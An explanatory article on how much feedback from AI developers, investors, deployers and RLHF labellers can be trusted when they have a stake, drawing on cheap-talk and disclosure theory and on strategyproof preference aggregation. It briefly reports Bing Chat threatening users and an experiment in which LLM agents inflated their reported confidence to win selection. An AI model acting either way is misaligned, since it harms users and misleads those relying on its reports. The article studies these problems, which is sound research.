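# How far feedback from AI developers, investors and deployers can be trusted when they stand to gain from the outcome

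## What interested feedback is and when it still carries information

Feedback on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any information that people use to change the system or the rules around it. In the narrow, technical sense, it means ratings, such as when a person reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one. In the broad sense, it also includes benchmark results, comments on draft laws, proposals for technical standards and reports on a model's risks. Much of this feedback comes from interested parties, which are people or organisations that gain or lose from the resulting decision. Interested feedback is any feedback that an interested party supplies.

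Developers train AI models and sell access to them, so good test results bring in customers and mild rules save money and time. Investors own shares whose value depends on those same results and rules. Deployers are organisations that use a model in their own product or work, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. They want cheap and reliable models, but they may also want the law to make the developer liable when the chatbot misinforms a customer. The three groups' interests can therefore conflict, and a deployer may have reason to dispute a developer's claims.

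Ratings act on a model more directly than any other feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer pays people, called labellers, to compare or rate many of a model's answers. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Commonly, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is set to $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score highly. (Some versions skip the reward model and use the human ratings directly.) A slant in the labellers' choices can therefore spread to many answers that no labeller read.

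### Four ways a stake distorts feedback

The crudest way to distort feedback is to make a false statement. For example, a developer might report a result it never obtained, or a labeller might mark the worse answer as better to push the model in a direction they like. Anyone who can get a record of what happened can tell whether the statement is false.

Selective disclosure means reporting true results but only the favourable ones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes turned aggressive and even threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems but, according to the paper, never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. The paper attributes this to public relations, which is an inference about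 motive. Whatever the motive, this kind of silence deprives other researchers of useful information without anyone having to say anything false.

A stake can also bias judgement without any intent to mislead. Someone whose career and savings depend on a technology may see its benefits more clearly than its harms. Casper and colleagues point to a study by Birhane and others of 100 prominent machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values related to system performance appeared far more often than user rights and ethical principles. This is evidence of what researchers attend to, but it doesn't show that any particular judgement in those papers was wrong. Sincere bias is hard to identify in individual judgements because there is no lie or hidden document to find. It mostly shows up when people with different stakes judge the same thing and disagree.

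The last distortion comes from choosing the question or the respondents, which can shape the result even when everyone answers honestly. In RLHF, the developer usually writes the labellers' instructions and picks both the labellers and the answers they compare. A labeller who must say which of two answers is more helpful cannot report that both are dangerous. Definitions can have a similar effect. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) call a system aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and they acknowledge that this leaves aside disagreement between developers and everyone else. An evaluator who adopts that definition can test a system flawlessly without learning whether the developer's intentions were good.

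AI companies' control over which questions get asked extends to research. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by number of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, one of the field's largest conferences. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* calls for a high standard of evidence before lawmakers commit to strong measures. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote it had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. These ties don't refute the article's argument, but leaving them out deprives readers of information they would want when deciding how carefully to check it.

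### Why the feedback is still worth having

Feedback from interested parties is hard to ignore because often no one else has the information. A developer knows what went into the training data, which safety tests the model failed before release and what the engineers changed afterwards. A deployer knows how often real customers complain. An investor knows what financing a project needs and on what terms. Outsiders used to be able to reconstruct more of this. Casper and colleagues write that before 2020 the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available, and that developers have since become more selective about what they share. Outsiders now depend more on interested feedback, and the stakes have risen too.

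If Microsoft had given an account of Bing Chat, a regulator that rejected all feedback from interested parties would have rejected that too. It is more useful to ask how much of what an interested party knows can reach the listener despite the distortion. Economists have two basic results on this, one for claims the listener can verify and one for claims the listener can't.

### Claims that nobody can check

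Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the harder case. A sender knows a fact and a receiver doesn't. The sender offers a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be verified (game theorists call this "cheap talk"), the receiver acts on it, and both of them care about the action. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the fact lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

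In a simple version of the problem, a regulator must decide how freely a developer may release a new model. Let $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, be how safe the model is. The developer knows $\theta$; the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator chooses a degree of freedom $a$ and wants it to equal $\theta$. The developer wants a little more, $\theta+b$, where $b$ is its bias, and both sides know $b$. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal, so the regulator's payoff is $-(\theta-a)^2$ and the developer's is $-(\theta+b-a)^2$. This is the "uniform-quadratic" case used in *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) and by many others since.

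Suppose the bias is 0.05, meaning the developer wants the regulator's estimate to be 0.05 above the true figure, and the regulator at first takes exact figures at face value. A developer whose model is at 0.30 will claim 0.35. The regulator knows this and subtracts 0.05, so the developer claims 0.40, and so on, until no exact figure is credible. A vague claim can still be credible, because with only a few messages available, any exaggeration would raise the regulator's estimate by more than the developer wants.

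To find the messages, cut the line from 0 to 1 at points $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and let each message name one interval. A regulator who hears an interval does best to choose its midpoint. A developer whose $\theta$ falls exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above, since otherwise developers just beside the cut would switch messages. Its ideal decision must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

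$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging this shows that each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. The lengths must also add up to 1, so with $N$ messages the first interval has length

$$\ell_1 = \frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}$$

and $N$ messages are possible only if that number is above zero. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models that give advice, uses the same formulas to work out how much a self-interested adviser could credibly reveal.

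With $b=0.05$ and three messages, the first interval is $(1-0.6)/3$, or 0.133. The next two are 0.333 and 0.533 long, so the cut points are 0.133 and 0.467. With four messages, the first interval would have a negative length, −0.05, so three is the most this developer can credibly use. The developer at 0.30 now has no reason to exaggerate, because the middle message brings a decision of 0.30, close to its ideal of 0.35, while the top message would bring 0.733. The same arithmetic for larger biases gives the following.

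| Bias | Most messages possible | Cut points | Regulator's expected squared error | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25 the lower of two intervals shrinks to nothing, and the regulator might as well not ask. Below that, a known and modest bias destroys surprisingly little. (These are upper limits. If the regulator has decided not to listen, the developer has no reason to say anything informative, and that is an equilibrium too.)

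The developer is itself worse off when its claims lack credibility. Blume and colleagues note that in equilibrium the sender's expected payoff is the receiver's minus $b^2$. At a bias of 0.05, the developer's expected loss is about 0.018. If it could commit to revealing $\theta$ exactly, it would lose only $b^2$, or 0.0025. So even a biased developer can have a reason to want an outside check on its claims, if it decides before it knows how the check will turn out.

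The threshold of 0.25 is specific to this example and isn't a general limit for real advice. Blume and colleagues show that a little random error in transmission can help. At a bias of 0.10, an error rate of 1 in 126 lowers the receiver's expected loss slightly, from 37/1200 to 36/1200, and with enough noise some communication becomes possible at biases between 0.25 and 0.5. But the two sides must have some interest in common. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, no equilibrium does better than meaningless babble, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture. Something similar holds for a party that wants the same decision whatever the facts are. A developer that always wants the loosest possible rule will always send whichever message loosens the rule most, so no two messages in use can lead to different rules. An investor who would oppose a bill whatever the evidence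 is in the same position, so the opposition carries no information about the bill.

The unequal intervals also bear on an old rule of thumb about testimony: people usually give more credit to a statement against the speaker's interest, because the hope of gain can't explain it. In the example, a developer that sends the lowest message, in effect "this model is not safe", narrows $\theta$ to a range 0.133 wide, while the highest message leaves a range four times as wide. But the developer that sends the lowest message isn't sacrificing anything. It prefers a decision of 0.067 to the decision of 0.30 that it would get by passing for average, because releasing such an unsafe model that widely would hurt the developer too. Apparent sacrifices in real life may also benefit the speaker. A developer that warns of its own model's dangerous abilities may lose some customers, but it also lets investors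 know that the model is powerful. A developer that asks for expensive safety rules may be able to afford them more easily than its smaller rivals can. Before giving a claim extra credit, a listener has to work out how much it hurts the speaker on balance, which is often hard.

### Claims that a listener can verify

Feedback from an interested party is much more informative when the party can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a "persuasion game", in which an interested party, "such as a salesman or a regulated firm", picks which data to show a decision-maker. His salesman may conceal any of his data about a product, and his reports may be vague but never false, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a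 demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proved that in every reasonable equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

This mechanism is usually called unravelling. Suppose developers have scores between 0 and 100 on a safety test, all equally likely, and each may publish its score or stay silent. If everyone stayed silent, a buyer would assume a score of 50, so every developer above 50 would rather publish. Once they have, the silent ones average 25, so every developer above 25 publishes too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Buyers therefore correctly assume that a silent developer scored zero.

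Milgrom's proof is neater. The salesman could always disclose everything, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. If the buyer reasons correctly, her estimates over all cases must average out to the true quality, whether or not the salesman conceals anything. Since her estimates under concealment are never lower than under full disclosure and have the same average, they can never be higher either, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing.

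This argument depends on the buyer knowing that the developer had something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the amount of data uncertain and left that for others to explore. If scores still run from 0 to 100 but only half of the developers have run the test, and buyers can't tell which half, silence may come from a developer with a bad score or from one with no score. Unravelling then stops at about 41. Developers with lower scores keep quiet, and even buyers who reason perfectly treat every silent developer as if it had scored 41. Even if 90% of developers have run the test, those scoring below 24 can still stay silent and be mistaken for developers who haven't run it.

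This is the usual situation in AI. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer ran, and a developer can avoid bad news by not running a test. Bing Chat was unusual because users had seen the failures, so everyone knew there was something to explain.

Other assumptions fail too. Readers have limited time, and Milgrom worked out a version in which the buyer can take in only some of the data, say three results out of thirty. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the three best, and the buyer, who knows there were thirty, assumes that the rest were no better than the worst of the three she saw. A buyer who thinks there were only three results will be fooled, and developers can exploit this on public leaderboards by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. The theory also works only if listeners notice what is missing and think worse of the speaker for it, and a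 busy lawmaker may do neither. Listeners must also agree on which results are bad. A high score on a hacking test may please a customer who wants a capable model and alarm a regulator, so they would draw opposite conclusions from its absence.

### Facts and preferences

Both results concern facts. A great deal of feedback isn't about facts, or only partly, and a stake matters differently there.

Someone with enough access can check whether a report of fact is correct. If a developer states that its model refused 188 of 200 dangerous requests, an outside evaluator can send the same 200 requests and count the refusals. The developer's stake is a reason to do the recount, but it hardly matters once the recount is done. A statement of preference can't be checked this way. When a labeller says they prefer the shorter of two answers, or a company says it prefers voluntary rules to binding ones,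 the statement may be insincere, but the only direct evidence is what else they say and do. Outsiders can still weigh the preference by considering how many people share it, how much it matters to them, who else the decision affects and whether anybody asked those others. They can also try to design a procedure in which nobody gains by misstating a preference, which economists call strategyproof.

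People who will live with a rule should have a say in it, even if they stand to gain from the outcome. A developer's preference for light regulation is as legitimate as anyone else's. The problem is treating it as a neutral finding, or counting it several times because the developer can afford to send more people to the meeting.

Most feedback mixes the two. "This law would cost us ten million dollars a year and we would have to leave the state" contains an estimate that an accountant could examine, a prediction about the company's own conduct that may also be a threat, and a wish for the law to fail. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He also argued that the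 discussion of this risk was still based largely on research questions and hypotheticals. Anyone can test the second claim by reading the research, whatever Casado's firm has invested in. The first is a view about whether acting too early or too late is the worse mistake, which no experiment can settle, and the people harmed by acting too late would mostly not be the firm's investors.

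## Labellers who misreport their preferences to steer a model

Most methods for training a model on human ratings assume that labellers report what they really prefer. But a labeller can have a stake in how the model turns out. She might own shares in a company it could recommend, or campaign for a cause she wants it to favour. People misreport even when they have less to gain. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where many workers falsely claimed the experience or devices that better-paid tasks required. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how store managers at the clothing chain Zara often inflated their requests for popular items that were running short, because the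 company's forecasts drew on those requests.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when labellers misreport their preferences to steer a model, and whether any training method can remove the incentive to do so. Their paper is purely theoretical.

### The model

Suppose $k$ labellers rate answers for a developer. A list of numbers, called features, describes each answer; one might measure brevity and another caution. Labeller $i$ has a weight for each feature, and her reward from answer $a$ to prompt $s$ is

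$$r_i(s,a)=\langle\theta_i,\phi(s,a)\rangle$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features, $\theta_i$ is her list of weights, and the brackets mean "multiply each feature by its weight and add up". If the features are brevity and caution, a labeller with weights (1, 0) cares only about brevity.

The developer gives each labeller $n$ fixed pairs of answers, and she picks one answer from each pair. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models commonly use to turn a difference in scores into a probability. An honest labeller chooses according to her own weights. A strategic labeller invents other weights and chooses from every pair as a person with those weights would. She can't alter the prompts or the answers on offer.

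A labeller can still exaggerate her preferences when she only chooses between two answers, because the formula estimates how strongly she prefers an answer from how consistently she picks it. Under the formula, someone who gets five more points of reward from one answer than from the other picks it 99.3% of the time, compared with 73% for a one-point lead. A labeller with a one-point preference can therefore appear to care five times as much by picking her preferred answer almost every time.

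In this setup, each labeller cares about how the finished model behaves and judges it by their true weights. The developer wants to maximise welfare, meaning the labellers' average reward. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a higher expected reward by labelling from invented weights than by labelling honestly, whatever the others do.

### How one labeller can ruin the outcome

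In a hypothetical case, two labellers compare two answers. Answer A scores ½ on brevity and ½ on caution, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on caution. One labeller cares only about brevity, with weights (1, 0), and the other only about caution, with weights (0, 1). The Pessimistic Social Welfare method estimates each labeller's rewards and maximises the total. With honest labels it picks A, whose total is 1 against ¾ for B.

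Suppose the brevity lover now pretends to dislike caution by labelling as if her weights were (1, −1). Her apparent reward from A falls to 0, so A's total falls to ½ and B wins. Her true reward rises from ½ to ¾, while the other labeller's falls from ½ to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that protects whichever labeller is worst off, because it makes the liar look like that labeller.

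They also prove that one lying labeller can do almost unlimited damage. To illustrate their construction, suppose ten honest labellers care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about how often the model mentions her employer, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. Answer A scores 0.9999 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Answer B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on mentions and 0.99995 on bullet points. If everyone labels honestly, A's total reward is 9.999 and B's is 0.01.

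The eleventh labeller then claims to care about bullet points and nothing else, with a weight of 10. B's apparent total becomes 9.9995, just above A's 9.999, so the developer trains the model to give answer B. The labellers' true total reward is now 0.01, about a thousandth of what it could have been, and the liar has gained 0.01. (The published proof adds up rewards where the paper's definition of welfare averages them, but the ratio is the same either way.)

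Bullet points are useful to the liar because no labeller prefers answers with or without them. When two answers differ only in bullet points, the honest labellers pick at random, so their choices cancel out and nothing offsets hers. She also loses nothing by lying about a feature she doesn't care about.

The example depends on letting her claim a weight ten times as large as anyone else's. If the developer rescaled all the labellers' weights to the same overall size, B would score about 1 against A's 10 and the lie would fail. But the brevity lover's lie would still work after rescaling, by 0.53 to 0.50.

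Many developers pool labels without tracking who gave which. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a finding by Siththaranjan and others that training on pooled labels implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for every rival it beats on each voter's list. Suppose three labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the two who prefer B pretend that A is the worst answer, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

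Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that pooled training can be strategyproof. Their result assumes that labellers always answer the same question the same way, that the training questions match those the model will meet in use, and that the model chooses between two answers in proportion to the labellers' votes. A false vote then only makes the model less likely to choose the answer the labeller prefers on that question. But developers usually train a model to produce whatever scores highest, and a labeller can then gain by voting falsely against a strong rival to their favourite answer.

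### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one where no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences) achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where $k$ is the number of labellers. This limit is 20% with five labellers and 1% with a hundred.

The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if an election has three or more possible winners and voters may rank the candidates in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Any election can be rewritten as a labelling problem. Each candidate becomes a possible answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeller who puts a weight of 1 on her favourite, slightly less than 1 on her second choice, and almost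 0 on the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof way to run the election, so it must either obey one labeller or only ever choose between the same two answers.

A method that always obeys one labeller can pick an answer that the others dislike. Suppose it obeys the first of five labellers, whose favourite is answer A, with B a close second, while the other four love B and rank A last. The method picks A, for a total reward of about 1, when B would have given nearly 5. A method that only ever picks from two fixed answers can also do badly, because nobody may want either of them.

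Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help in the worst case either. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof lottery must be a mix of dictatorships and rules limited to two outcomes. If $k$ labellers each have a different favourite but share a second choice they like almost as much, any dictator the lottery picks gives a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice would have given nearly $k$. More data can't fix this, because the problem remains even when the developer knows every labeller's reported weights exactly.

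Real disagreements may be milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied a random dictatorship to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (from 2,387 annotators). It lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. The worst losses come when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, a pattern they didn't find in these datasets. They assumed the recorded choices were sincere, so their result measures the welfare lost to strategyproofness but not how much lying it would prevent.

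### Why a median resists lies

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies when voters might rank the options in any order, but preferences are sometimes more orderly. Suppose five labellers are choosing how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 1, and each wants the result as close as possible to her ideal point. Their ideal points are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9.

If the developer takes the average, honest reports give 0.46. The last labeller can work out that the other four reports add up to 1.4, so she can report 3.1 to bring the total to 4.5 and the average to 0.9. If the developer takes the median (the middle report), the result is 0.4, and it stays at 0.4 whether she reports 0.9, 3.1 or any higher number. She could change it only by reporting less than 0.4, which would move it further from the 0.9 she wants.

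Limiting reports to the scale would also make the average harder to manipulate, since the most she could do is report 1 and move the result to 0.48. But everyone else would have the same reason to exaggerate. If all five do, the reports settle at 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average happens to be 0.4 again, but the developer no longer knows what anybody wanted.

The median is less accurate than the average even when nobody lies. In this example, the squared distances from the result to the five ideal points add up to 0.292 at the average and 0.31 at the median, which is 6% more. Huang and colleagues calculated the largest possible increase. For a single number, the squared error can at most double. For a linear prediction rule with $d$ adjustable coefficients, it can be up to $d+1$ times as large as under ordinary least squares, and no strategyproof rule that avoids randomness can guarantee a smaller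 multiple.

The median also resists coordinated lying. If every labeller prefers results closer to her own ideal point, no coalition can make one of its members better off by lying without making another worse off. But the median doesn't protect against changes in who the labellers are. In the table, colleagues of the last labeller, who also want 0.9, replace some of the other labellers.

| Reports | Average | Median |
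|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 3.1 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.9 |

If three of the five labellers want 0.9, they get exactly 0.9 without having to lie. Averaging would at least give the other two some influence.

### The pessimistic median algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to models with many features. They call their method the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable.

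1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from her own $n$ choices.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights she labelled by. The more choices she made, the smaller the region.
3. Pick one point from every labeller's region and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every combination of points gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score every policy, meaning every way the model could behave, by its reward under the least favourable median in the set. This is the pessimistic part.
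5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Labellers have little to gain by lying because the developer is assumed to be able to raise or lower each feature without affecting any other, so that the achievable combinations form a box. The best policy then turns a feature fully up if its median weight is positive and fully down if it is negative, which in effect is a majority vote on each feature. If a labeller likes caution and the median weight on caution is already positive, she has what she wants. If the median is negative, claiming to like caution even more won't change it, and pretending to dislike caution can only help the other side.

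With unlimited data, honest labelling would be exactly optimal. With limited data, estimation errors can make a weak preference for caution look like a dislike of it, so a labeller may gain a little by overstating what she really wants. The authors prove that this sort of exaggeration doesn't hurt welfare. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that labeller $i$ can gain by misreporting is

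$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when her comparisons say little about some of the ways the model could behave. Halving this limit takes about four times as many comparisons. The constant isn't small: the proof contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward and is about 150 when that reward is 5.

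The limit on lost welfare has two parts. With $k$ labellers who each make $n$ comparisons, one part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ as labellers join, and the other grows like $k/\sqrt{n}$. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make at least four times as many comparisons to stop the second part growing, which means at least eight times as many in total.

The paper's welfare guarantee also depends on an unstated assumption. The proof relies on the median and the average converging as more labellers join, provided extreme preferences are rare. They do converge if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. Suppose 30% of labellers put a weight of 1 on a feature and 70% put −0.1 on it. The average is +0.23, so the model should turn the feature up. The median is −0.1, so the algorithm turns it down, and adding labellers from the same population won't change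 that. Random dictatorships also serve this kind of intense minority badly. Any method that ignores claims about intensity because people can fake them will also ignore sincere claims.

The box assumption is hard to believe for text, because a developer can't make answers much shorter and more thorough at the same time. The algorithm also requires the features to be known in advance and rewards to be weighted sums of them. It is better treated as a demonstration that resistance to lying is possible under stated conditions than as a method ready for developers to use.

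### When one party picks the labellers

All these guarantees take the labellers, prompts and answers as given, but the developer usually chooses them and also has a stake in the outcome.

Suppose half the available labellers want a caution level of 0.2 and half want 0.8. A developer who hires 51 of the first group and 49 of the second gets a median of 0.2. Replacing two of the first group with two of the second raises the median to 0.8, while the average moves only from 0.494 to 0.506. So the median, the rule that best resists lies, can be extremely sensitive to who is hired. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in ordinary RLHF, who enters the labelling pool already determines how much each person counts. They add that whoever sets those weights holds the power, and they leave open who that should be.

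Prompts matter as much. In the pessimistic median, $\kappa_i$ depends only on which pairs a labeller sees, so she can't influence it, but the developer can by choosing the pairs. If no pair compares a model that admits uncertainty with one that bluffs, the labels will contain no information about which one people prefer.

Instructions can shift every labeller's report at once. If the guidelines tell labellers to reward a friendlier tone and each of the five moves her report up by 0.2, the median also rises by 0.2, although nobody has lied to the developer. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026) analysed the same problem in soil measurement in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*. A landowner who earns credits for carbon in the soil can dry the ground before the sensors read it, which makes most sensor models overestimate the carbon. Comparing the readings exposes the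 manipulation if different types of sensor respond by different amounts, but not if every reading rises equally, because the reports then look exactly as they would if the soil held more carbon.

The nearest equivalent for labelling would be a second group of labellers that someone else recruits and instructs. If the two groups disagree about the same answers, the recruitment or the instructions are a likely cause.

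### Paying labellers to tell the truth

Payments can reward honesty even when nobody can check an answer. The best-known scheme is peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. It pays a labeller according to how well her report predicts another labeller's.

In an example with figures from *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), each labeller privately judges an answer safe or unsafe. If she thinks it safe, a randomly chosen colleague has an 80% chance of thinking so too. If she thinks it unsafe, the chance that the colleague thinks it safe is 40%. The scheme turns her report into the matching forecast of the colleague's report and scores it as $2p-p^2-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to what the colleague actually reported. If the colleague is honest, a labeller who thinks the answer unsafe expects 0.52 points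 for reporting so and 0.20 for lying. One who thinks it safe expects 0.68 for honesty and 0.36 for lying, so either lie lowers the expected score by 0.32 points.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) stresses that a labeller's own view must carry information about her colleague's. Otherwise, giving the same answer every time scores at least as well as honesty. Even when it does, labellers who all report "safe" every time each score 0.92, more than they would by being honest. If only 40 labellers out of 100 agree to do this, their average score still rises from about 0.63 to 0.68. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) partly fixes this by choosing the scoring formula so that honesty scores higher on average than any other equilibrium.

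The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for her own answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate guesses, as well as answers that turn out more common than people predicted. If 60% of labellers choose A when the typical guess was 50%, everyone who chose A earns a bonus of $\log(0.6/0.5)$, or 0.18, and those who chose B lose 0.22. This rewards honesty because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so each labeller should expect her own true view to be the one that others are most likely to underestimate.

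Both schemes assume that labellers care only about the payment. To see what a stake does, let a labeller gain $G$ if the developer makes a certain decision. Let $p_H$ be the chance of that decision if she reports honestly and $p_L$ the chance if she lies, and let $S_H$ and $S_L$ be the payments she expects in each case. She is honest when

$$S_H+p_HG\;\ge\;S_L+p_LG$$

which rearranges to

$$S_H-S_L\;\ge\;(p_L-p_H)\,G.$$

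To deter a labeller from lying, the payment she risks by doing so must be at least her stake in the outcome times the amount by which the lie changes its probability. Jurca and Faltings state the same principle for online reviews in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*.

At a dollar a point, a lie in the example above lowers the labeller's expected payment by 32 cents. Suppose one label shifts the odds of a product launch by one in 100,000. A labeller whose shares would gain $2,000 from the launch gains 2 cents in expectation by lying, so she stays honest. A manager with a $200,000 bonus riding on the launch gains $2, and the rate would have to exceed $6.25 a point to keep him honest. A company with a billion dollars at stake gains $10,000 in expectation from each false label. If the company's employees agree on what to say, their combined effect on the decision grows,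 and they lose less in score because their reports match. The developer, which sets the payments, may have the largest stake.

The condition can be fully met when a report is a choice between two options, but some distortion always remains when it is a number. Suppose a reporter distorts her estimate by $x$, which costs her $mx^2$ under a typical scoring formula and gains her $gx$ through the decision. Her best choice is $x=g/(2m)$, which shrinks as the payments rise but never reaches zero. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, proved more generally that if a decision depends on the reports at all, no finite budget removes manipulation completely, even when the payer can check the reports against what later happens. The effect grows with the ratio of the stakes to the budget. They knew of no peer prediction scheme that dealt with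 outside stakes.

Their result on bribes is more hopeful. If the reporters have no stake in the outcome but a third party wants to buy their answers, a large enough budget can make bribery unprofitable and eliminate the distortion.

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, by contrast, assume that people care about the decision. Each person states what every option is worth to her, the option with the highest total wins, and each person pays for the loss her report caused the others. Suppose one labeller values model B at $30 and two others value model A at $20 each. A wins by $40 to $30. If the first labeller claims that B is worth $50 to her, B wins, but she must pay the $40 the others lost. Since B is worth only $30 to her, she ends up $10 worse off than if she had told the truth.

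*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) adapts these payments to RLHF. When a developer has to estimate what labellers value from their choices, honesty is only approximately optimal. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) shows that the error in those estimates then limits how much a labeller can gain by lying.

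Colluders can defeat VCG payments cheaply. Suppose two colleagues value B at $10 each, against the same $40 for A, and both claim to value it at $50. B wins by $100 to $40. With only one of them, B would still have won by $50 to $40, so neither changed the result alone and neither pays anything. VCG payments also measure preferences in money, which gives more influence to people who can afford to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoided payments because they considered them often impractical.

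### Tests and detection

Huang and colleagues describe a 2015 laboratory study by Perote and others in which participants misreported more when the experimenters fitted a line by ordinary least squares than when they used a strategyproof method. That supports the idea that people misreport more when they can gain from it, though the task was regression and didn't involve chatbots. However, according to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), laboratory subjects sometimes misreport even when the procedure gives them no reason to, perhaps because they don't understand it.

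*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) directly tested, on language models, whether a reward for accuracy can outweigh a stake in the outcome. The experimenters fixed each agent's answer and evidence, then asked it to report its confidence under different rewards. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral condition, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cut-off for selection. Adding a reward for accurate confidence cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The added reward reduced the exaggeration but did not outweigh the stake, as we would expect from the condition above when the reward for accuracy is too small.

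Catching a strategic labeller from her labels alone is much harder. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeller who pretends to have weights (1, −1) makes the same pattern of choices as an honest labeller with those weights, so no statistical test on the labels can tell them apart. The developer needs other information, such as her employer, her behaviour elsewhere or the facts being judged.

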